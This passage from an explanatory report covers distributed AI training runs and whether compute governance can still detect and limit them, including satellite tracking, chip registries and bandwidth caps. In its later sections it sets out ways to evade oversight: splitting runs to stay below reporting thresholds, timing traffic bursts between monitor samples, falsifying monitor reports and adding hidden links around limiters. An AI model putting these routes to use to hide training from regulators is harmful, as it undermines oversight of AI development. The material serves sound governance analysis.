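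Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used 4.5 times as many operations as training. That is surprisingly high, because generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight and training on it takes about 6. The participants would have had to generate at least 13 tokens for each one the trainer used. Some of the excess came from groups with no advantage, which the software discarded and replaced. The figure may also reflect the chips' capacity rather than the operations they performed. Epoch AI explains that generation takes more chip time than its arithmetic suggests because the chips spend much of that time reading weights from memory.

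The run worked better as a test of logistics than as a way to improve the model. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B, but on the 2025 edition it scored 64.9 to QwQ-32B's 64.8. INTELLECT-2 was also slightly worse at following instructions. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite an independent evaluation in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B overall, though they note that this may be unrelated to where the rollouts came from.

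For INTELLECT-3, later in 2025, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster, with 512 H200 chips connected by 400 Gbit/s links. It trained a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion weights. During reinforcement learning, 16 servers updated the weights and 44 generated rollouts, and each step took about 25 minutes. The model scored 88.0 on the 2025 AIME, compared with 82.0 for another company's post-trained version of the same base model.

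Neither the technical report nor Prime Intellect's announcement, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), explains why the company used one site. Limited bandwidth would have caused delays but probably wouldn't have ruled out using several sites. At INTELLECT-2's download speed, the 212 GB of weights would have taken 48 minutes to arrive, about the time of two training steps, and the software accepted rollouts up to eight steps old. The company more likely used one site because the project began with supervised fine-tuning on all 512 chips, which needed fast links. With that cluster in place, it had little reason to recruit outside contributors and check their work. It also ran thousands of isolated test environments for code, which are easier to manage in one place.

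Developers have reason to use asynchronous methods, which tolerate delay, even in centralized training with fast links. Some rollouts are far longer than others, and a system that waits for the longest leaves most of its chips idle. INTELLECT-3's rollout machines loaded new weights in the middle of an answer and continued generating it. Without this, each step took more than twice as long.

### Larger runs across several sites

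In 2026, the software company Cursor used distant clusters to train a much larger model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights, continued its pretraining on code, and then applied asynchronous reinforcement learning. Cursor's summary of the report says the reinforcement learning spanned multiple regions. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* quotes a Cursor researcher who said it used three, sometimes four, clusters around the world.

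Fireworks AI provided the system and sells it to others, so it has an interest in presenting distant clusters as practical. Its explanation is plausible, though. In its sample setup, a full copy of the weights is 1,024 GiB, but the average difference between consecutive versions is 20.3 GiB. At INTELLECT-2's download speed, the full copy would take about four hours to download and the difference about five minutes (calculated).

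Few weights change because the updates are tiny and the rollout machines use rounded numbers. In the usual 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At INTELLECT-2's learning rate, an optimiser like Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.0000003 per update. Eight updates in the same direction would cover a fiftieth of the gap, so only about one weight in 50 would round to a new value (calculated). The trainer keeps the 32-bit weights and sends only the rounded values that changed and their positions.

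This compression is lossless, unlike the methods for shrinking gradients, because the receiver gets exactly the same rounded weights as from a full download. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) uses the same approach. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports cutting the data sent by a factor of more than 100 in a live run over the public internet. In *AReaL-DTE* (2026), clusters can pick up the changes from shared storage, so they need no direct connection to the trainer.

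Composer 2 is better evidence than INTELLECT-2 that this works for a strong model. It scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software bugs, and Cursor describes that score as comparable to those of leading systems. But Cursor spread out only the generation of rollouts, which is easier to distribute than training, and Fireworks AI acknowledges that the trainer still needs dense, tightly connected hardware.

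### How much of frontier training could move elsewhere

How much this matters depends on the share of computation that goes to generating text, and the public evidence on that is poor. In 2024, all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 0.2 percent of its chip time. For a future 10 GW run, Epoch AI expects much of the computation to go to rollouts and synthetic data instead of pretraining, but it gives no percentage. INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 don't show the share for a full training run, because both started from models that other companies had pretrained. The share at the leading companies has probably risen well above DeepSeek-V3's, but this evidence is consistent with anything from a modest fraction to well over half.

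The split within reinforcement learning is better documented. Kryś and colleagues say there can be 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass, but they appear to count every generated token as a separate pass, so their ratio is a poor measure of chip time. In INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning, 73 percent of the servers were used for generation. The table applies that figure to different shares of reinforcement learning in training and assumes that all other training needs fast links.

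| Reinforcement learning's share of chip time | Chip time that needs fast links | Chip time that could be elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 63% | 37% |
| 80% | 41% | 59% |

The earlier example of 33,000 H100s running for 100 days uses 3.3 million chip-days. If reinforcement learning took half of that time, about 1.2 million chip-days could be at other sites, but the developer would still need all 3.3 million. It might need more, because chips that generate text spend much of their time reading from memory. The distant chips would also have no rollouts to generate until pretraining finished, though they could produce synthetic data or work on another model in the meantime.

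Synthetic data is even easier to produce across scattered sites, because the machines can use the same fixed model for weeks. INTELLECT-3's first round of supervised fine-tuning used about 217 billion tokens, many of them from reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 generated. At 4 bytes per token, the dataset is less than 0.9 TB, smaller than the weights of DeepSeek-V3. Prime Intellect could use the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning without running the model to regenerate it.

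Rollout sites still need a lot of hardware if the model is large. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte even at 8 bits per weight, so a site needs at least 13 chips with 80 GB each, connected by links fast enough for them to generate text at a reasonable speed. The site doesn't need a fast link to other sites, however.

### What the holder of a copied model can do

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can skip pretraining. The least demanding use of the weights is running the model. Kryś and colleagues point out that one Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 GB of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. The weights would have to be compressed to about 6 bits each or fewer to fit (calculated), which may reduce quality slightly. A machine like this might serve one person or a small office, but serving many users takes a cluster of specialised chips.

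Changing the model's behaviour is also fairly cheap. Full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes per weight, as pretraining does, but low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights *W*, the model uses

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains 26 million weights. With *B* 16 columns wide and *A* 16 rows high, the two contain 164,000 weights between them, or 0.6 percent as many. Only these need gradients and an optimiser's running averages.

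At that rate, a 32-billion-weight model would have about 200 million added weights, which take up 3.2 GB during training. The original weights, compressed to 4 bits, take up 16 GB. Both fit in the 32 GB of a single RTX 5090, with some room left for activations. Training on 10 million tokens, enough for many specialised tasks, would take about five hours at 35 percent utilisation. Pretraining the same model on as many tokens as Llama 3 was trained on would take the card about 1,300 years, even if it had enough memory (all calculated).

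LoRA also reduces communication. Two people could exchange gradients for all 200 million added weights in under two minutes over a 60 Mbit/s line, compared with almost five hours for the full model. The 4-bit weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 take up 336 GB, so one server with eight H100s could fine-tune it with LoRA.

It is less clear how far such methods can improve a model. The Composer 2 report describes a growing literature arguing that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already reach. If so, training should raise the model's average score but not its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Both rose in Cursor's run, which suggests that the training also added solutions the model had rarely or never found before.

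The starting model still matters a great deal. Cursor tested this on a smaller model by continuing its pretraining for three different lengths of time and then giving each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code before reinforcement learning scored higher after it. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that larger gains than INTELLECT-2's would probably require a better base model or better training problems.

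Large-scale pretraining is still needed mainly to produce a better base model. Someone who wants a model with a new architecture, or with much broader knowledge than any available model, has to train it on trillions of tokens, exchanging gradients between accelerators throughout. Others can build on the result only if its owner publishes the weights or someone steals them.

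## Could a large training run be hidden?

The case for compute governance assumes that outsiders can find the chips used in a large training run. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the best-known version of the argument. They named four properties that make computing power easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models:

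- Detectability: large-scale training takes thousands of chips, usually in a big building that uses a lot of power.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, while anybody can copy a published algorithm.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- A concentrated supply chain: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and NVIDIA had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs.

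Sastry and colleagues conceded that training across many data centres could undermine detectability. The other properties do not in principle depend on where the chips are, but an official who wants to count chips or switch them off has to know who has them, which gets harder as the number of sites and owners grows.

The earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 33,000 H100s for 100 days and draws about 47 MW. The chips alone would cost about $1 billion.

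### One large site

Three features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite images, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Local permits often list the number and size of the generators, and sometimes include building plans and the owner's name.

Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, on a Google building in Omaha and calculated a cooling capacity of 210 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. Where it could compare its estimates with other evidence, they were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value, though it had tuned its model on some of the same data. It has also made larger mistakes. It initially estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin,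 far too much for a building that size, because it had misidentified the type of cooling.

Images are also useful for checking what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days before the announcement shows unfinished foundations. The same report says aerial photographs of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permission for 15.

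Outsiders can detect large sites in less open countries too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images, that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 170 MW and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI concluded that one of its buildings was operating, in part because moving fans had left coloured streaks in the picture. At the utilisation assumed earlier, the site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days (calculated). The images don't show whether Huawei uses it for training.

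However, efforts to track data centres have large gaps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed only 13 sites, all in the United States. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It says it may miss many sites below 100 MW. Some places publish no permits, some cooling systems are hard to see from above, and the companies that rent a site's chips often remain unknown. The Federation of American Scientists adds that satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look too generic.

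The missing half is not necessarily secret. Epoch AI is a small organisation that uses commercial images and public records, and a government could add tax files, grid data and intelligence. Better sensors may also help. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing it on data centres.

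Still, the 47 MW example falls in the range where public tracking is weakest. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks average about 200 MW each, including cooling (calculated). *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that 831 data-centre sites were under construction worldwide in September 2025, with a combined capacity of over 23 GW. That averages 28 MW per site, so another site of 47 MW would hardly stand out. Neighbours and local officials would know that a data centre was there, but they would need information from its owner to know what it was for, because most large data centres hold ordinary servers, as Sastry and colleagues point out.

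If the authorities know about the site, they can use its power supply to estimate the most computation it could perform, and they can order the owner to stop. The owner loses no efficiency by keeping everything in one place.

### Several medium sites joined by fibre

Splitting a training run between sites linked by good fibre slows it only slightly, as NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia showed. The total chips, power and spending stay about the same, but each site is smaller and easier to overlook.

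In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a 2025 article in Transformer, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that governments could still keep track of decentralized training. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even across several locations, so governments would have few buyers to watch. Heim and Pilz add that secret construction is unlikely because it is expensive and suitable sites and chips are scarce. They also expect the sites to need so much fibre between them that the digging would be easy to notice.

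These arguments are convincing for the largest runs. It is hard to imagine anybody building the 23 linked sites of Epoch AI's 10 GW design unnoticed. They are weaker for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, because its sites would look like many others now under construction and a smaller model needs much less network capacity between them. Large fibre projects are therefore a useful warning sign mainly for very large models.

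Spending is harder to hide than buildings. At Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, a 47 MW facility with its chips costs about $1.4 billion, whether it is in one place or five. A listed company could not easily keep that spending from its auditors and investors, though a government with a classified budget might. Financial evidence is already in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes estimating the computing power of five leading developers partly from financial filings.

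Chip ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But the world then had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, so other owners held roughly 4.6 million. The example run would need less than 1 percent of those (calculated).

Developers can also rent chips, and Kryś and colleagues worry about customers who divide one run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold, which they call compute structuring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Each provider knows how much compute it supplies to a customer, but not the customer's total. Transformer suggests that the government could have providers share this information. Kryś and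 colleagues agree that sharing would help but say that work on customer checks is moving too slowly.

### Many small sites on the internet

A training run could use sites that nobody would notice individually, connected by ordinary internet lines. But the sites would then have to synchronise infrequently, so the run would need more computation to reach the same result. The owner would need more chips or more time, and total electricity use and spending would rise.

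| | One large site | Several medium sites on fibre | Many small sites on the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | none | a few percent | about half with eight replicas, possibly several times as much with thousands |
| Power and heat | conspicuous at frontier scale | same total, less at each site | larger total, little at each site |
| Construction | one large project | several ordinary ones, plus fibre for large models | little or none |
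| Chip purchases | tens of thousands | about the same | more, or the same number for longer |
| Money | over $1 billion | about the same, plus the network | more |
| Staff | one team | teams at several sites | many technicians or outside participants |

The chip and staff figures in the table are for the example run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Spreading the run across several sites makes the buildings less conspicuous, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips somebody has to buy, and it tends to increase the number of people who know about the project.

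Of the four properties, excludability weakens most. A government can order a company to disconnect a data centre, but Kryś and colleagues warn that a network whose participants coordinate among themselves, with no company in charge, would leave no obvious person to order. They call this a loss of "shutdownability", and it would affect running models as well as training them. Anyone who wants to serve an ordinary open-weight model to many users still needs a large cluster, where a government could intervene.

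So far this is a warning about future networks. Kryś and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no training network was fully decentralised. In the 2026 Pluralis-8B run, only Pluralis's own machines averaged the weights, so the company could have ended the run by switching them off.

Dispersal reduces quantifiability less, because the number of operations is the same wherever the chips are. If the penalty for dispersal is large, it even helps the regulator, because wasted operations count towards a FLOP threshold and a dispersed run would therefore reach it with a weaker model than a centralised run would. However, it is difficult to add up the contributions of owners who may not report them.

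Epoch AI expects internet networks to stay behind the frontier this decade, more for lack of chips than for lack of bandwidth, even though many of the world's AI chips may be idle for long periods. But it also concludes that if regulators can enforce rules only at large data centres, they won't be able to regulate the models that internet networks can train. The estimate also applies only to networks that have to attract participants. A government could buy chips instead, and its main obstacles would be export controls and limited supply.

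### How large a run, and for how long

Much of the disagreement is about the size of the run. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between reaching the frontier and reaching a fixed level of ability. Frontier runs keep growing, so they remain expensive and limited to a few companies. A fixed level takes less computation every year as algorithms improve, and that computation also gets cheaper as chips improve. Heim, Pilz and Epoch AI are mostly concerned with the frontier, whereas a legal threshold stays the same until someone changes it. Several years after a law passes, a run that only a few companies could once afford may be affordable for many others and easier to disperse.

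*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that dispersed training above proposed thresholds looks feasible at extra cost, although this conclusion extrapolates far beyond any scale tested so far.

Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites as the strongest sceptic, makes a broader objection. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. He seems to overstate what governance would require. Regulators would not have to supervise every computer, because the chips suitable for large training runs are specialised and come from a few companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* itself takes a more moderate view, that large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed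 training continues to scale. The 2026 training runs over the internet suggest that this scaling has slowed, but there are too few of them to be conclusive.

The supply chain may also become less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory AI chips need) as Huawei. It expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Huawei would still make far fewer chips, but a tracking system that relied only on NVIDIA and its suppliers would miss a larger share of the total.

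### Thresholds that follow the run

Two laws already in force set their thresholds by the total computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

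Both laws count the total compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are. Ten sites that each perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same model add up to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both thresholds. A developer that divides a run among cloud companies therefore has the same legal duties, though a violation is harder to discover because the authorities depend largely on what the developer reports.

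Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's compute threshold but below California's, and DeepSeek-V3 is below both. Covenant-72B, the largest internet training run described earlier, used about a twentieth of the compute set by the EU threshold. Training dispersed over the internet is therefore not yet a problem for these laws.

Rules about clusters depend more on location. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report large clusters but defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre. The US export rule of November 2026 instead counts the chips in linked data centres together, so how the owner distributes them matters less.

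### The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips

A much stricter proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction, and they want governments led by the United States and China to halt its development. Their draft treaty has three tiers:

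| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited |

These limits are low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the prohibited amount of compute, and training Covenant-72B took about half of it, which would have required approval. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP requires about 330 H100s running for 100 days and draws roughly half a megawatt (calculated). Nobody could expect to detect such a run reliably from satellite images.

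The draft therefore also regulates small groups of chips, and would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 35 percent utilisation, they perform 5.5 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so they would take three weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and nearly six years to reach 10²⁴. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve these times (calculated). An unregistered group of this size could run small experiments but could not reach the prohibited level alone in any reasonable time.

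Several groups working together could reach that point sooner, so the draft also limits the run as a whole and provides for tracking chips. The 16-chip limit would probably have affected most participants in Covenant-72B, because a server with eight B200s counts as about 18 H100-equivalents by NVIDIA's ratings (calculated). Those affected would have had to move their servers to monitored facilities.

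The disadvantage is that such a low limit would cover many university laboratories and small companies. Sastry and colleagues recommend the opposite, exempting small-scale computing from regulation to protect privacy and limit the economic cost. The choice depends mainly on how dangerous a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could be. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they chose a low threshold because they consider setting it too high much worse than setting it too low. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

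### Tracking chips, money and people

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip. Sastry and colleagues suggest that manufacturers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, and that each chip carry a physical identifier that is hard to remove. How to add one cheaply without damaging the chip is still an open question. Few factories can make advanced chips, so new unregistered ones would be very hard to obtain. Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies locate them using sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use and inspections.

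A registry becomes outdated if chips move without a new entry, so some proposals add location checks. A server at a known place could send a chip a signed message and measure how long the reply takes. At the speed of light in fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. This could reveal that a chip had left the country where it was supposed to stay, but not what it was calculating or whether it was being used together with chips elsewhere.

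Customer checks would cover rented chips by having cloud companies verify who their large customers are and report heavy use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a measure like this, the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power. Providers could also look at the type of work. Sastry and colleagues note that a cluster serving users has constant internet traffic, while one used for training usually reads data stored on site. Reinforcement learning blurs that distinction because most of the machines it uses generate text. Transformer identifies reinforcement learning as the development most likely to make tracking harder.

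Rahman recommends thresholds on a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, and chips of similar speed can have very different amounts of memory. Every site in a DiLoCo run must hold a complete replica of the model, so a memory limit restricts the size of the model a site can train without splitting it over slow links, while a limit on speed alone restricts only how quickly the site works. Rahman also recommends forensic accounting, which means tracing payments for chips, electricity and buildings.

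Whistleblowers can report information missing from records. A large run needs engineers, technicians and buyers, any of whom might contact the authorities if they trusted the law to protect them. California's act already protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious safety risks. Such protection is less useful in a country whose own government runs the project, and detection there would depend more on foreign intelligence services.

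Inspectors can examine the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to monitored facilities until engineers develop tamper-resistant ways to check a chip's use remotely. For suspected undeclared sites, their draft provides for challenge inspections, which a government can demand when it has grounds for suspicion. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has its own satellite imagery team to support this kind of work. For a small data centre in an ordinary building, though, the grounds for suspicion would more likely come from chip records, accounts or an employee than from satellite images.

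## Limiting links between chips to verify that no training takes place

Inspectors who have found a cluster still have to determine what it is used for, but few owners would let a rival government examine their code, data or weights. Several researchers therefore propose checking only how much data passes between groups of chips. Replicas of a model exchange gradients during training, but they don't need to communicate with each other to answer users' questions. If the links between groups are slow enough, the owner can keep serving users while showing that the chips are not training a large model together.

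Limits on links between chips are now common in treaty proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found limits on bandwidth or latency in five.

### Traffic in training and in use

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate both kinds of traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. A gradient in 16-bit numbers takes up 1.34 TB, and each replica sends one and receives one at every step. With steps of about 10 seconds, a replica in training needs

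2 × 1.34 × 10¹² bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second.

When the same model serves users, each chip processes at most about 10,000 tokens per second, and a token takes 2 bytes to send. A group of 72 chips therefore needs

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second.

Rounded to powers of ten, that is 10¹¹ against 10⁶, a factor of about 100,000. The comparison holds only for traffic that enters or leaves a replica. Chips within a replica exchange a lot of data during both training and inference, because tensor and expert parallelism work the same way in both. A bandwidth cap therefore has to apply at the boundary of a whole replica.

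### From the fixed set to a switch on the cable

Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as the "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work. The chips would come in pods, groups with fast links inside and a very slow connection to everything else. Each chip would accept fast links only from others in its pod, and secure hardware would disable the chips if somebody changed their firmware or connected additional chips.

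Repairs are a practical problem. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a pod of 128 chips would have an unexpected interruption about every 16 days (calculated). Not every fault requires a new chip, but O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace broken chips securely as an open question.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, in which every chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator sets how many others each chip may connect to and can change this limit later. Encrypting all traffic between chips could enforce the limit, because a chip without the right key could not read what it received. The H100 can already encrypt its PCI Express traffic, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that NVLink would need similar circuits of its own.

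Both versions rely on security features in the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) moved the limit into the network equipment so that it would also work for chips already in use. It suggests pods of 128 H100s, the number that held one replica of Llama 3. A physical switch would set each pod's outside connection either to a normal speed, such as 400 Gbit/s, or to about 1 Mbit/s. Inspectors could check the switch in person or by camera without learning anything about the model.

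Scher and Thiergart derived the lower speed from Llama 3. In plain data parallelism, each pod would have to send and receive 131 GB/s. Serving users would take at most 85 KB/s, even if the pod did little except read long questions. To allow for methods such as DiLoCo, they assumed that a cheating developer could send a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. A cap of 1 Mbit/s, or 125 KB/s, leaves enough bandwidth to serve users and would slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold. They present the figure as an illustration, and it depends heavily on their guess about compression.

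Pipeline parallelism leaves a smaller margin than Scher and Thiergart suggest. They imagine 128 pods that claim to serve users but secretly train one very deep model, with a pipeline stage in each pod. If the layers are 5,000 numbers wide, the cap lets through 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. They compare the compressed rate with Meta's training of Llama 3, which was about 2,000 times faster. But their hypothetical model is much larger than Llama 3, so it would process fewer tokens per second on any network. If each stage were as large as Llama 3, a pod could calculate about 21,000 tokens per second, and with compression the cap would slow it only 17-fold (calculated). Hundredfold compression is also less speculative than it was in 2024, since Ramasinghe and colleagues have achieved it with an 8-billion-weight model.

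The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also sets a bandwidth threshold, but it is 25,000 times the proposed cap. The draft treats chips as one cluster if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s. In the earlier example, eight clusters could train DeepSeek-V3 with about 5 Gbit/s each, so this test alone would not count them as one cluster. The draft also covers chips "networked to perform workloads together" at any speed. That wording would include the eight clusters, but inspectors would need some other way to find out that the chips were working together.

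### The 2026 prototypes

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a small mixture-of-experts model, then used other models to generate text, images and video. A program on each server counted the bytes that passed between the two servers.

| Activity | Traffic between the servers |
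|---|---|
| Training, either model | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Writing text | about 10 KB/s on average |
| Generating images, one request every two seconds | peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Generating short videos | bursts below 1 MB/s, with long gaps |

A training run with infrequent synchronisation also stood out, because its occasional exchanges were far larger than anything in normal use.

Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s, eight times as high as Scher and Thiergart's. A 16-bit gradient for the 8-billion-weight model would take about four and a half hours to cross a link at that limit, so their 400-step training run would have taken at least 74 days. For a model with 671 billion weights, a single gradient would take more than two weeks. These times are calculated.

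The same limit would be too low for some honest users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 need up to 1.4 MB/s. Images are a bigger problem, because a single server with two older chips came close to the limit, and a rack of newer ones could produce far more. Compression would help, but the limit would still have to vary with the size of the group and the type of work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin agree that limits should fit the workload, but an owner who obtains a generous allowance for images can use it for something else.

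Their prototype raises an alarm but does not block traffic. It samples the traffic every 15 seconds, so an owner could time short bursts to fall between samples. A second alarm, triggered by more than 2 GB of traffic in an hour, is meant to catch such bursts. The more basic weakness is that the program runs on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the owner could easily falsify its reports.

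They also report that Amodo, which works on verification hardware, built a limiter in 2026 that does restrict the traffic. The limiter uses a data processing unit, a programmable processor that handles network traffic, to control each chip tray's connection.

### Cables, limiters and software

| Method | Lead time | What an outside verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the fast cables | very short | that inspectors or cameras can see every remaining connection |
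| Software monitoring | a few weeks of an engineer's time | the owner's reports |
| Hardware limiter | up to two years | the device, and that no traffic goes around it |
| Limits built into chips | at least until suitable chips are on sale | the manufacturer, and the chip's resistance to tampering |

Unplugging cables needs no new technology, but it would not be enough on its own, because the servers still need some connection to receive questions and return answers. An ordinary Ethernet cable carries at least 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s), almost ten times what Scher and Thiergart thought a heavily compressed training run would need. The remaining cable would therefore also need a limiter.

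Software monitoring is the cheapest option, and companies could adopt it before any law or treaty required it. It might build some confidence between parties that already trust each other a little, but a government that suspects another of cheating would learn almost nothing from it.

A hardware limiter is the most promising way to verify that no training takes place among the methods that work with existing chips. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated its feasibility as high and expected it to take less than two years. Companies also have their own reason to install one, because slow outgoing links make a model's weights harder to steal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic's security measures already include limits of this kind. However, verification needs much slower links inside the data centre and inspectors who can check them.

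A limiter does not work if the owner can add a hidden link. Scher and Thiergart warn that 500 Mbit/s, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed run. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a cheater could tamper with only a few devices and use them to carry averaged gradients between pods.

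Limits imposed by equipment outside the chip are also easy to reverse. This could make an agreement easier to sign, since a country can restore its clusters if the agreement ends, but it also means a government could break the agreement quickly.

### Loading a model

A strict cap would make the chips almost unusable, because an operator has to load a model before serving it. At 1 Mbit/s, the weights of Llama 3 405B would take about 75 days to load. Scher and Thiergart would let the operator switch to the fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

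A cheater could use those moments to merge replicas. At 400 Gbit/s, sending the weights takes 16 seconds. With six-second steps, each replica would train alone for nearly 29,000 steps between merges, compared with the 500 to 1,000 that Douillard and colleagues tested, so the model would probably be worse. Allowing fast transfers only into the pod would be safer, because loading a model requires only inbound transfers, while merging replicas also requires each pod to send out its own weights. As another safeguard, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the operator may load them.

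### Large models and small tests

Operators often spread a large model over many servers when they run it. DeepSeek has run V3 on groups of 144 H800s, and capping the bandwidth between servers in such a group would make the model hopelessly slow. The cap can instead apply only to traffic entering or leaving the whole group, or pod, but a larger pod can also train more on its own. At 35 percent utilisation, a pod of 128 H100s could match the computation used to train Covenant-72B in about four months. It would need around 70 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but a single rack of 72 Rubin chips could do so in about seven years if it used 8-bit arithmetic throughout (all calculated). A limit on the number of chips in a pod would therefore have to fall as chips improve.

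Sarbakysh and Moskvin used only four chips and models that fitted on one or two of them. Larger models should make training easier to recognise, because gradients grow with the number of weights, unlike text. It is less certain that legitimate work at a large company always produces traffic like that in their tests. They left out KV caching, in which a system stores intermediate results from earlier text to avoid recalculating them. An operator that moves those results between pods would need much more bandwidth than one that sends only text.

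Companies also use many of their chips for research experiments, which may include training runs. The cap suits chips set aside for serving users, but applying it to a research cluster would stop much of the legitimate work there.

### Reinforcement learning under a cap

A cap is less effective against reinforcement learning. For example, INTELLECT-3's trainer had 128 chips, which would fit inside one of Scher and Thiergart's pods.

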